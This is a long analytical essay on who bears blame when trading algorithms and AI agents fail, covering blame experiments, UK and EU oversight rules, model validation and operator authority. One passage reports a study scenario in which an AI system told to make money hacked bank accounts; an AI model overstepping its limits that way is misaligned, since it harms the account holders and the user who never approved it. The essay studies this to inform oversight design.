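The main argument for no-blame reporting is that a firm can't fix problems it doesn't know about. Suppose a trader makes a small error that colleagues have a 20% chance of discovering. If the trader would lose $100,000 in bonus for hiding it, the expected cost of keeping quiet is:

20% × $100,000 = $20,000

A trader who cared only about money would admit an error only if the penalty for admitting it was less than $20,000. The firm can encourage reporting without forgiving everything, by punishing honest reports less, punishing concealment more, or checking more often. Traders also care about their consciences and reputations, and some would confess whatever the penalty.

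Fear of blame can also make people slow to use a kill switch. Suppose only 5% of alerts of a certain type are real, ignoring a real one costs $10 million, and stopping the algorithm costs $100,000. Ignoring an alert costs 5% × $10 million = $500,000 on average, five times as much as stopping. The firm should want its trader to stop every time, even though 19 out of 20 stops will look like a waste of money afterwards. If managers complain about each of those 19, the trader will learn to wait. Tyler's head of trading stopped a system that was working properly, and he probably would not have done so at a firm that would have held the lost profits against him.

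The opposing argument is that people are more careful when they have something to lose. A trader who knew they would never face consequences might well click through every warning. Min and Borch point out that many small trading firms use their owners' money, which gives the owners a strong incentive to supervise closely and build dependable systems.

This argument is convincing for owners because they can pay for better software, hire more staff or refuse to run a risky strategy. It is much less convincing for a supervising trader, who can often contribute little beyond attention. A bigger penalty might make the trader watch more closely, but the trader still couldn't read 711 warnings in 40 seconds. For that kind of problem it is better to limit what the algorithm can do. Marti, Lawrence and Steele, in *Constructing Envelopes*, studied how the American securities industry and its overseers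 set limits on high-frequency trading between 2009 and 2016, and found that such limits could work without anyone fully understanding the algorithms.

On balance, firms should not punish staff for honest mistakes they report promptly, or for stopping an algorithm on reasonable suspicion. They should punish staff who hide errors, or who ignore a clear warning when they have the time and authority to act on it. None of these studies measured whether firms with such a policy have fewer accidents, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

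A firm can't promise that outsiders will be as forgiving as its managers. A frank incident report may help colleagues avoid the same mistake, but a regulator could later use it as evidence against the person who wrote it. Traders who know this may leave out the most useful details, even if they trust their managers completely.

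## Experiments on whether people blame the human or the machine

An experimenter can change one detail of an accident, such as how the software worked, and test whether people then blame the human less, which a researcher observing a trading room can't do. If Elish is right, people judging a given error should blame the human supervisor more than the automation, its maker or the employer, even when the supervisor could do little about it. Most experiments on this question involve cars, drones or hospitals, and only a few involve money.

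### Supervising a drone with one option or six

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights. When a flight ran into trouble, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with six options and others with four, two or one.

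The system always left the right action available for the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

Participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else and were less inclined to feel they had caused the crash. They could have rejected that option but did so in only about 3% of decisions, so the veto probably did not feel like a real choice. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, although neither option could have saved the last drone. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes they could have avoided, since they gave their ratings only after all ten flights.

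It is unclear whether the single-option group assigned the responsibility they did not feel to anyone or anything else. Ratings of the system's developer did not change. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that ratings of the AI did not change either, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

These people were judging themselves, and others might have judged them differently. A trader may feel guilty about a loss nobody blames them for, or feel blameless and still lose the job. Because the pop-up at Citigroup offered two buttons, a trader faced with it would probably feel responsible even if the warnings were unreadable.

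Restricting people's choices improved their decisions only when a single option remained. A firm that limits its traders' choices but still leaves them more than one option may therefore gain little safety, while the traders still feel responsible for the results.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Earlier research on cars measured how onlookers assign blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver intervened and swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene.

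When only one driver made a mistake, people gave that driver a rating of about 82 in the first study, compared with about 19 for the other driver. It made no significant difference whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. These are the average ratings from the second study:

| Main driver | Standby driver | Blame on the human | Blame on the machine |
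|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 70 | 60 |
| Human | Machine | 73 | 49 |
| Machine | None | – | 76 |

The first row describes the situation closest to a trader watching an algorithm. The machine received 16 points less blame than when it drove alone, although it made the same mistake. People rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they were not simply expecting less of the machine. The machine's rating combines blame on the car with blame on the company that made it, so the company probably also received less blame when a human was present.

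The gap in blame between human and machine disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The main finding otherwise held up and became the title of the published version, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020).

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes caused by either a human driver or a self-driving car, and they blamed the car more for the same mistakes. So people don't seem to favour machines in general. Humans seem to get more blame than machines mainly when one is supposed to back up the other and both fail.

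Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found a much larger gap. They recruited 250 people to read about a car that drove itself successfully for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled its driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's.

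The driver in the story was either attentive or distracted. People recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but their estimates of the driver's ability had no significant effect on how much responsibility they assigned. They also treated a driver whose mind had wandered much like one who had chosen to read the news.

Beckers and colleagues did not vary how much time the driver had, so participants may have been blaming distracted drivers for their inattention rather than for failing to do the impossible. But participants also held the attentive driver mainly responsible, which is harder to justify. About 80% of them had rarely or never driven such a car and may not have known how difficult it is to take over suddenly.

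The gap may be larger than in the earlier research because the car signaled for a human to take over instead of making an obvious mistake. If people think a machine has done its job by handing over control, they have little reason to blame it for what happens next. A trading system that sends an alert a few seconds before a large loss could receive less blame for the same reason, even if the trader had no time to respond.

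### Real control and nominal control

Two more recent projects varied the human's control directly. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments with 780 people in total. In the scenario, an AI system operated by a nurse wrongly classed a hospital patient as low priority, and the patient died. In one version the nurse had to approve each decision, in another the nurse could step in when necessary, and in a third the system ran without human control.

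People held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions, whether the job was to approve every decision or to watch for the occasional bad one. They held the nurse much less responsible in the third. That difference was larger than 1.39 in Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

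In the second experiment, the researchers also varied how well the system was designed for human control. A well-designed system responded to the considerations the relevant people would think decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the design did not meet this standard, people held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible, but held the nurse no less responsible.

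This result is worrying for a trader with a badly designed screen, because evidence of the bad design may add to the blame on managers without reducing the blame on the trader. It also does not quite match Elish's account, in which designers and managers go unnoticed. People did notice them once they learned about the design.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, tested an even weaker form of control. They found that people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have switched to manual mode, even when the human had no time or ability to do so. In one of their scenarios, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), a planner leaves a widow's account to a stock-picking robot, which puts all her money into a company that declares bankruptcy hours later. People blamed the planner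 more if the robot had a manual mode.

Blaming the planner is not always irrational, because the planner could have chosen the investments personally. But deciding to use the robot is different from being able to stop one bad trade. People seem to have treated the planner as able to stop the trade because the planner had chosen to use the robot.

A kill function could have the same effect as manual mode. If a trader can use it only after the algorithm has done most of its damage, it gives the trader little control but makes it easy to blame the trader for not using it.

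The manual-mode experiments also produced evidence against the crumple zone. According to Dinerstein, people still held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the human operator, although manual mode reduced the difference. An override may therefore shift some blame to the supervisor without making the supervisor the main culprit.

### Sharing a bank job with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about two-member teams that processed bank loans, in which an employee worked with either an AI system or a human colleague. In each scenario, an audit found the team responsible for an error, such as discrimination against applicants, and participants divided responsibility between the two members. Some participants imagined that they were the employee,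 while others judged somebody else.

| Study | Who judged the employee | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a human partner | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious error | An observer | about 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor error | An observer | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The employee | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | The employee | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
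| 4 | An observer | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |

Each share is out of 100, with the rest going to the partner. The effect in the first study was small because people's answers varied widely:

d = 7.0 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 0.24

Observers gave the employee nearly two-thirds of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, although nothing in the story suggested that the employee was more at fault. People judging themselves were a little more lenient, but they also took a larger share when paired with an AI. In the first study, their share with an AI partner was still just under half.

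In the second study, Nyilasy and colleagues also asked how freely each member of the team could act. People saw the AI as more constrained than a human colleague, and this accounted for about 44% of the extra responsibility they put on the employee:

5.33 ÷ 12.15 ≈ 44%

This explanation suggests that people might blame a trader less if they learned that the trader's choices were also narrowly constrained, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not test that. They also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis beforehand, though the effect appeared in all four.

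These experiments are among the closest to trading because they involve financial work, an unclear chain of causes and an internal investigation that has already blamed the team. However, sharing a task with an AI is not quite the same as supervising it, and no real money was at stake.

### Escaping blame by delegating

Other experiments suggest that using a machine can protect a person from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this in a German laboratory with 149 people and real payments. Participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether a third person's bonus would depend on their own answers or on those of a substitute, which was another participant in some groups and an algorithm in others. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room.

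The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They set separate amounts for success and failure, with and without delegation, and the amount that matched what actually happened took effect. On average, people added money even for failures, so greater blame meant a smaller reward:

| Result | Decision-maker used own answer | Decision-maker delegated |
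|---|---|---|
| Failure, human alternative | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Failure, machine alternative | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Delegating to a machine improved the reward for failure by about 44 cents, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.041), while delegating to a human improved it by a nonsignificant 10 cents or so. Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether these effects differed, so this is weak evidence that machines protect people better than human delegates do. People also did not delegate to the machine significantly more often, so they were probably not trying to exploit the protection.

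Delegators in this experiment could not watch or overrule the algorithm after making their choice, so they were more like someone who invests in an automated fund than a trader who can cancel an algorithm's orders. Their lighter treatment is therefore compatible with the hospital experiment, where people held the nurse less responsible when the system ran without human control.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) included a scenario in which a user told an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts to do so. The 50 participants judged the AI more harshly than the user on blame, causation and whether it could have foreseen the result. The average ratings for foreseeing the result were 68 for the AI and 38 for the user. The user had set a harmless goal and had not approved the hacking, whereas a trader often chooses the algorithm's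 settings and watches it work.

Using an algorithm seems to reduce blame less for people who keep the final decision. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, an algorithm had recommended release. People blamed the algorithm for this advice, but they blamed the judge no less than one who had decided alone. They blamed the judge slightly more in the first two samples, by about 9% of the scale, but not in a third.

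Ignoring the algorithm's advice to jail the driver also increased blame slightly in the first two samples, by about 6% of the scale. So a trader who follows a model's recommendation can't count on the model as an excuse, but wouldn't necessarily be blamed less for ignoring it.

The evidence on investors mostly concerns whether they delegate, rather than whom they blame afterwards. Klement's *Robo-advisers are easy to blame* summarises a 2019 experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues in which investors who tended to blame others for failures were more likely to delegate. Investors also preferred an algorithm to a human manager. The experiment did not establish why, though Klement's title suggests that they wanted something easy to blame.

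### Does blaming the machine let the firm off?

Whether people appear to blame the human or the machine depends partly on how researchers ask. Suppose someone rates a trader's and a firm's blame for a loss at 60 each. If researchers also ask about the software, that person can rate it 60 too without changing the other ratings. But if the person has to divide 100 points of blame and does so equally, adding the software reduces the trader's and the firm's shares from 50 each to about 33, even if the person's opinion of the firm hasn't changed.

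Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, found that people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that these people also blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately. Nyilasy and colleagues had people divide responsibility between two team members and left out the bank, so their results can't show whether people would have blamed the employee more than the employer.

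Studies that include the employer have found different results. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes an experiment in which people thought a company should bear more responsibility when a service robot made a costly mistake than when a human employee did. It also describes research in which people were less inclined to blame an organisation for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. People may expect a company to take responsibility for a faulty robot, but see a biased algorithm as less malicious than a biased employee.

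### Employers, regulators and courts

Most participants in these experiments read a short story about strangers and answered at once. Their answers are a reasonable guide to how newspaper readers react on the first day, but a much weaker guide to how a regulator decides after two years of reading logs and interviewing witnesses, under rules that place most duties on the firm. Regulators penalized the firms in the Knight and Citigroup cases, so any instinct to blame the nearest human did not determine those results.

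Employers probably judge in conditions closer to those of the experiments, because they may have to decide quickly whether to suspend somebody. Unlike most participants, they also have a stake in the answer. A manager who approved a bad screen has a reason to blame the trader who used it, though the manager may also know better than an outsider that the screen was bad. None of these experiments tested managers judging their own staff after a real loss.

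A trader who feels responsible just because they had two buttons may admit fault before anyone has checked whether either would have worked. An employer should treat such an admission as evidence of what the trader did, but not as proof that the trader could have prevented the loss.

Courts also face the problem that a machine can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI. Each juror divided legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

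About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI at first. Its share did not always pass to the company. Suppose a juror gives the AI 20% of the blame, the company 50%, the user 20% and the victim 10%, and the AI's share then drops to zero. If the company's share rises to 70%, all of the AI's blame has moved to the company. If the company's share rises to 60% and the user's to 30%, half of it has moved to the user. Some blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

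In a trading case, the firm would be the company deploying the system and the trader would be its user. A court that started with the software and then looked for a legal person to hold responsible could therefore place some of the blame on the trader. But the jurors in these experiments did not hear witnesses or deliberate together, and many trading disputes never reach a jury. Professional judges, whom the experiments did not test, may also be better at separating what a trader did from what the trader could have prevented.

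## Human oversight rules for AI in finance

The mock jurors who learned that an AI can't legally be at fault had to move its share of the blame to a person or a company. British financial regulators decided in advance that the firm and a named senior manager are responsible. In 2026 MPs, regulators and lawyers argued about how much that manager needs to understand. The question had become more pressing because firms were starting to use AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions themselves. An execution algorithm decides how to sell what a trader has told it to sell, while an agent may also decide what to sell and whether to sell.

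### The MPs' question and the regulators' reply

On 20 January, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise British financial policy, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee urged regulators to give up a "wait and see" approach and to test how firms would cope with market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). It also asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how far senior managers must understand the systems they oversee.

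Senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, and what is reasonable depends partly on what they ought to have known. Nobody could honestly accept the job if it required knowing why an AI system made each trade. But if trusting the supplier's word were enough, managers could do what the PRA fined TSB's Carlos Abarca for doing. The MPs wanted the FCA to say where the duty lies between these extremes.

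No senior manager role exists specifically for AI, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks responsibility will probably fall on the head of operations. But the PRA already expects banks to name a senior manager for algorithmic trading. A bank that gives a trading desk an AI agent could therefore have two managers who might be responsible for it, and should specify each one's duties in writing.

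The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied in April, and the Treasury Committee published their replies in *AI in financial services* (2026). All three rejected the charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach and argued that existing rules already cover AI, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how its rules, including the senior managers' regime, apply to AI. The FCA committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice, but not to making new rules.

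When the two regulators consulted the industry in 2022, respondents said the existing regime for senior managers was sufficient to deal with AI risks (the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023)). Firms made little use of AI agents then, and the respondents had little reason to ask for stricter duties.

### Five roles for the human

A week after the MPs' report, the FCA announced a review of the future of AI in retail finance, led by executive director Sheldon Mills. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) sorts AI systems by which of five roles the human plays. In the first three, a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it, or takes its advice and then decides. In the fourth, the person approves an action the AI has prepared. In the fifth, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits and the person watches the results.

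Mills expects many firms to move towards the later roles by 2030, but trading firms did so long ago. A trader who starts a VWAP algorithm and watches it sell all day has the fifth role, although the algorithm is much more predictable than an AI agent.

This matters because Mills is more confident about the earlier roles. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that he found the accountability regime robust for the first three, but expected systems to become more opaque as people delegated more to them. Mills writes that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. The law firm Slaughter and May asks in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) what will happen "when the human in the loop disappears".

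No firm told Mills that the regime should change, though many were unsure how to comply with it as they automated more. Mills defends it partly by warning that firms racing to adopt AI might start "internalising regulatory sanctions as a priced risk" (quoted in A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). This is a good argument for personal accountability, because a manager can't set money aside for a ban the way a bank can for a fine.

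The argument works only for people who help decide whether to adopt AI. An operator who fears a ban can monitor the system more anxiously but can't slow the race to adopt it.

Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they took reasonable steps. He did not define those steps, and according to CMS's *The Mills Review*, the planned reform of the regime is not expected to define them either.

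### The guidance arrives

The FCA published its guidance on 19 October, more than two months before the MPs' deadline. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. Its three main subjects are governance and accountability, consumer protection, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins reproduced in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

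David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers warned the FCA was about to act against AI failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. If both are right, some managers may not learn what the FCA requires until it penalises someone for failing to comply.

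Examples have advantages over a precise rule. The technology changes quickly, and a checklist can lead people to complete it and stop thinking, as Knight's compliance staff seem to have done.

Oversight rules should be able to specify what a manager must understand without requiring a degree in machine learning. A manager responsible for a trading agent ought to know how much it can lose before something stops it, who can stop it and how quickly, and how the firm would learn that the supplier had changed the model. The manager should also know what the agent does when a price feed fails. At Citigroup, the software substituted a price of −1, which anyone could have recognised as a bad idea without technical training.

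In November the FCA addressed AI agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, also focused on senior managers in June, when it consulted on 12 "sound practices" for them (Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026)).

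This emphasis is mildly good news for operators, since regulators are not proposing to hold them primarily responsible for AI, but it doesn't stop employers from dismissing them.

### Can a human validate the model?

Before a bank relies on a model, someone independent of its developers is supposed to validate it by checking that it works well enough for its purpose. The Bank of England set out principles for managing such models in 2023 and planned to build on them in 2026. At roundtables with the Bank, the industry has discussed whether a human can validate the most complex AI models at all.

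A validator can read the formula of a simple model. The 9% rule that Waddell & Reed used in 2010 fits on one line, and a careful reader could notice that it ignored the price. A large AI model has no such formula to read, so the validator has to test what it does.

Testing has limits that are easy to calculate. Suppose a validator runs 1,000 independent trials of a trading agent and finds no bad orders. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

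(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

If the agent sends 600 orders a minute, a failure rate of 0.3% means nearly two bad orders a minute. In an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, it would send 306,000 orders. To show with the same confidence that it averages fewer than one bad order a day, the validator would need about 918,000 trials without a failure. A computer can run that many, but no person can review them all, so the human's job is to judge whether the tests were good, particularly whether they resemble the market the agent will face.

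The model may also change after the tests. A&O Shearman notes that models can become less reliable over time and can answer similar questions differently, which makes it hard to reconstruct later what happened. HSF Kramer, another law firm, describes a move from validating a model once to monitoring its results continuously. That is sensible, but it makes a manager's signature less informative. A manager who approved an agent in January had no control over the supplier's update in March, unless the manager could have insisted on being told first.

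Some failures would be invisible to any validator inside one firm. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Bank is working with foreign counterparts to simulate whether AI agents trading in the same market might all start to buy or sell together. An agent could pass every test alone and still do harm when trading alongside others, much as Waddell & Reed's algorithm did among high-frequency traders. The operator and senior manager at a single firm can do little about this, so it would be unfair to expect either of them to prevent it.

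### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, describes the person watching the system in much more detail than the British rules do. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

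- understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider must build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

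The word "authority" improves on the EU's rules for algorithmic trading, under which the trader in charge of an algorithm may have to telephone someone else to use the kill function. The rest of Article 14 is also better than a rule that requires only an override. Citigroup's pop-up gave its trader two buttons, so it would have met a rule that required only a way to cancel, but it would have had difficulty meeting one that required the trader to be able to interpret 711 lines of warnings correctly.

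But the Act's high-risk list does not include trading. In finance, it covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while a faulty trading agent mostly distorts prices and loses the firm money. Firms that trade with AI in the EU must still follow the algorithmic trading rules.

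Under the EU AI Act, many systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers are high-risk. A bank could use one AI system to trade and another to score how well its traders respond to alerts. Article 14 would probably protect the traders from careless use of the scoring system, but it would give them no right to a usable stop button on the trading system.

Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A bank should check the current text before relying on either date.

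Even where Article 14 applies, it may not help overseers much after something goes wrong. Its duties rightly fall on the provider and the deployer, who can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. However, Article 26 encourages the employer to document that its overseer was competent, trained and authorised to intervene. The employer could later use those documents to argue that the overseer has no excuse.

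### Does a responsible human solve the problem or hide it?

Legal scholars disagree about whether putting a human in the loop is a good idea, partly because they use the phrase for different arrangements.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2020), law professor Dirk Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues argue that regulators should strengthen control inside firms by making particular managers personally responsible for AI. Regulators, they argue, don't have the staff or expertise to examine every system from outside. The proposal addresses what they call the black box problem, in which nobody seems able to answer for an AI system's result because nobody understands how the system reached it. A manager who is personally responsible has a reason to ask questions, commission tests and refuse a system that nobody can explain well enough. Such a manager can't use the black box as an excuse, because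 they chose to use the system. In some cases, Zetzsche and colleagues would also have an independent committee review the firm's AI.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared the oversight required by 41 policies with research on how well people can provide it. Overseers often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Green argues that oversight rules give a false sense of security. An agency can buy a faulty system, assign an official to oversee it, and point to the official when someone objects. The rule makes the system look legitimate, and the agency and its supplier can escape responsibility.

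In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers wrongly assume a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The combination may instead have new weaknesses, such as a bored human who suddenly has to take over in a crisis, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did. They also point out that a human may be in the loop to catch errors, to slow the process down, or mainly to take the blame, among other reasons. They want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system.

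A senior manager at a trading firm can fund better controls, limit the trading agent or refuse to buy it, while the operator can only watch the agent and use the controls the firm provides.

Zetzsche and colleagues make a convincing case for holding the senior manager responsible. The manager can cap how much of a particular share the agent buys without knowing why it chose that share. If nobody can explain the agent well enough to set a sensible cap, the manager can leave it switched off. A supplier may have misled the manager, or the board may have overruled them, but the "reasonable steps" standard leaves room for both defences.

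The same argument does not apply to the operator, who did not choose the black box and can't return it. Green's criticism is much stronger in the operator's case. The operator's presence reassures the firm and its clients, but the operator may have neither the time nor the information to catch a mistake. Experiments suggest the public would blame the operator anyway, just as people blamed the nurse no less when the hospital's AI was badly designed.

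Green's evidence mostly comes from government decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant or pay a benefit. Trading supervisors have an advantage over those officials, who may never learn that a decision was wrong, because they see losses within seconds. This fast feedback doesn't help with rare faults, since a trader can spend years learning to tell when an algorithm is about to lose money in an ordinary way and still have no experience of it failing badly.

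Green would instead require institutions to justify a system, and show evidence that any proposed oversight works, before they use it. He also wants public approval, which would be hard to apply to a trading firm's secret strategies. Apart from public approval, his proposal is close to Zetzsche's, under which a responsible senior manager should do roughly the same things. Green objects to using an operator as a substitute for that work.

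Financial regulators have mostly favoured accountability for the whole process over human approval of each output. The FCA judges firms largely by results, and the algorithmic trading rules require approval before an algorithm goes live and monitoring afterwards, but not approval of each order. The drawback is that a bad order can go out without anyone having looked at it. In fast trading, though, a person approving each order would usually have only a fraction of a second to review it.

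### An agent that sends 600 orders a minute

Suppose an AI agent makes 12 trading decisions a minute and splits each into 50 orders, so it sends 600 orders a minute. To review a decision or an order properly, the one operator supervising the agent has to compare the share, size and direction with the firm's existing position and check whether the agent's reason makes sense. If each review takes 20 seconds, which is quick, the operator can do three a minute.

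| What the operator must approve | Items a minute | Seconds available for each | Share the operator can review properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | 600 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Every trading decision | 12 | 5 | 25% |
| Only decisions flagged as unusual | 2 | 30 | 100% |

Approving every order would be meaningless as oversight here. The firm would need 200 operators to do it properly, and a single operator clicking "approve" ten times a second would only add a name to the log. City AM's *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* makes the general point that AI runs at a pace "no human oversight function can match".

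Approving every trading decision is more realistic. It would take four operators, which a large bank could afford, but it would delay each decision by at least 20 seconds. The delay would make an agent useless if it trades on price gaps lasting less than a second, but would hardly affect one that builds up a position over a week. A firm that chooses not to pay for four operators for the slower agent is making a decision about cost, and should not later claim that approving every decision was impossible.

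Requiring approval only for unusual decisions looks like the best arrangement, and it is close to what Mills calls review by exception, but it has two weaknesses. First, something has to identify the unusual decisions, and if the agent does this itself, it may miss exactly the cases it has misunderstood. Second, unusual decisions come in bursts. If the market falls and the number of flagged decisions jumps from 2 to 20 a minute, an operator who can review 3 a minute falls behind by 17 a minute. After five minutes, 85 decisions are waiting, and the last will wait about 28 minutes. The operator will have to guess, approve everything, or stop the agent.

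The operator could also let the orders go and check a random sample. Suppose a fault makes 1% of orders bad, or six a minute. An operator who checks three orders a minute has an even chance of finding a bad one only after about 23 minutes:

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%; 69 ÷ 3 = 23 minutes

By then the agent will have sent about 138 bad orders, so sampling is a poor way to stop a fault. It is still a reasonable way to check whether the agent's general quality is slipping.

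There remains one kind of approval that a human can give with proper care, which is approval of the agent's limits before it starts. Suppose each order can be worth up to $20,000. If a fault makes the agent buy as fast as it can, it spends:

600 × $20,000 = $12 million a minute

Suppose a faulty trading agent buys $200,000 of unwanted shares every second. An alert operator who takes 90 seconds to notice, understand and stop it will leave the firm with $18 million of those shares. A hard limit of $5 million on the agent's total position would stop it after 25 seconds, whoever was watching, and the firm could spend a whole afternoon choosing that limit in advance.

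The example also suggests how to divide responsibility. If the firm had no limit, whoever let the agent run without one is responsible for the first $18 million, unless they had a good reason. An operator who then watched a clear alarm for another ten minutes without pressing a working stop button would be seriously at fault for the losses in that time. An investigator who sees only the final loss and the operator's name could not separate these two parts of the loss.

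Requiring an approval click wouldn't improve matters. People in the drone experiment rarely used their veto, even with seven seconds for each decision.

### Giving the operator authority to match the duty

The simplest remedy is to give people power over whatever they must answer for. If a firm holds an operator responsible for an agent's losses, the operator should be able to lower the agent's limits and stop it without asking anyone. If the firm doesn't want to give this power, it should hold the operator responsible only for raising the alarm.

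A firm can let an agent's operator tighten its limits at any time but require someone else's consent to loosen them. This addresses the usual objection that someone who profits from an agent should not be free to loosen its limits.

Operators also need enough time to use their authority. Even an operator with full power over an agent can't review 600 orders a minute. A firm should therefore test its operators in realistic drills, record how long they take to notice a fault and act, and treat that time as the fastest response it can fairly demand. If operators need 90 seconds in a drill, when they know that something is about to happen, they will hardly be faster when a fault is unexpected. A regulator could use the same records to show that managers knew the operators were too slow. That risk might discourage some firms from running drills, but it is also a reason for regulators to require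 them.

### Protecting people who press stop

A firm that promises not to punish staff for stopping an algorithm on reasonable suspicion should extend the promise to agents. A regulator could strengthen the promise by treating retaliation as a breach, much as it would treat retaliation against a whistleblower.

Operators might stop the algorithm too often, but a firm can count false alarms and improve the operator's screen if there are too many.

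A more serious objection is that stopping an agent may protect one firm but endanger the market. If hundreds of operators used a protected right to stop in the same minute, they could deepen a crash that none of them caused, as firms' automatic pauses may have done in 2010. Exchanges are better placed to deal with this because they can pause trading for everyone at once, as CME did during the 2010 crash. It would be unreasonable to ask an operator to keep a possibly faulty agent running to provide liquidity for others.

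### Making firms and developers pay

The last group of remedies would make firms liable, and hold operators liable only for dishonesty or recklessness. Firms already bear most of the official penalties for trading failures, and they choose the system, the limits and the number of operators. Making them liable without proof of fault would remove much of the reason to look for an individual to blame.

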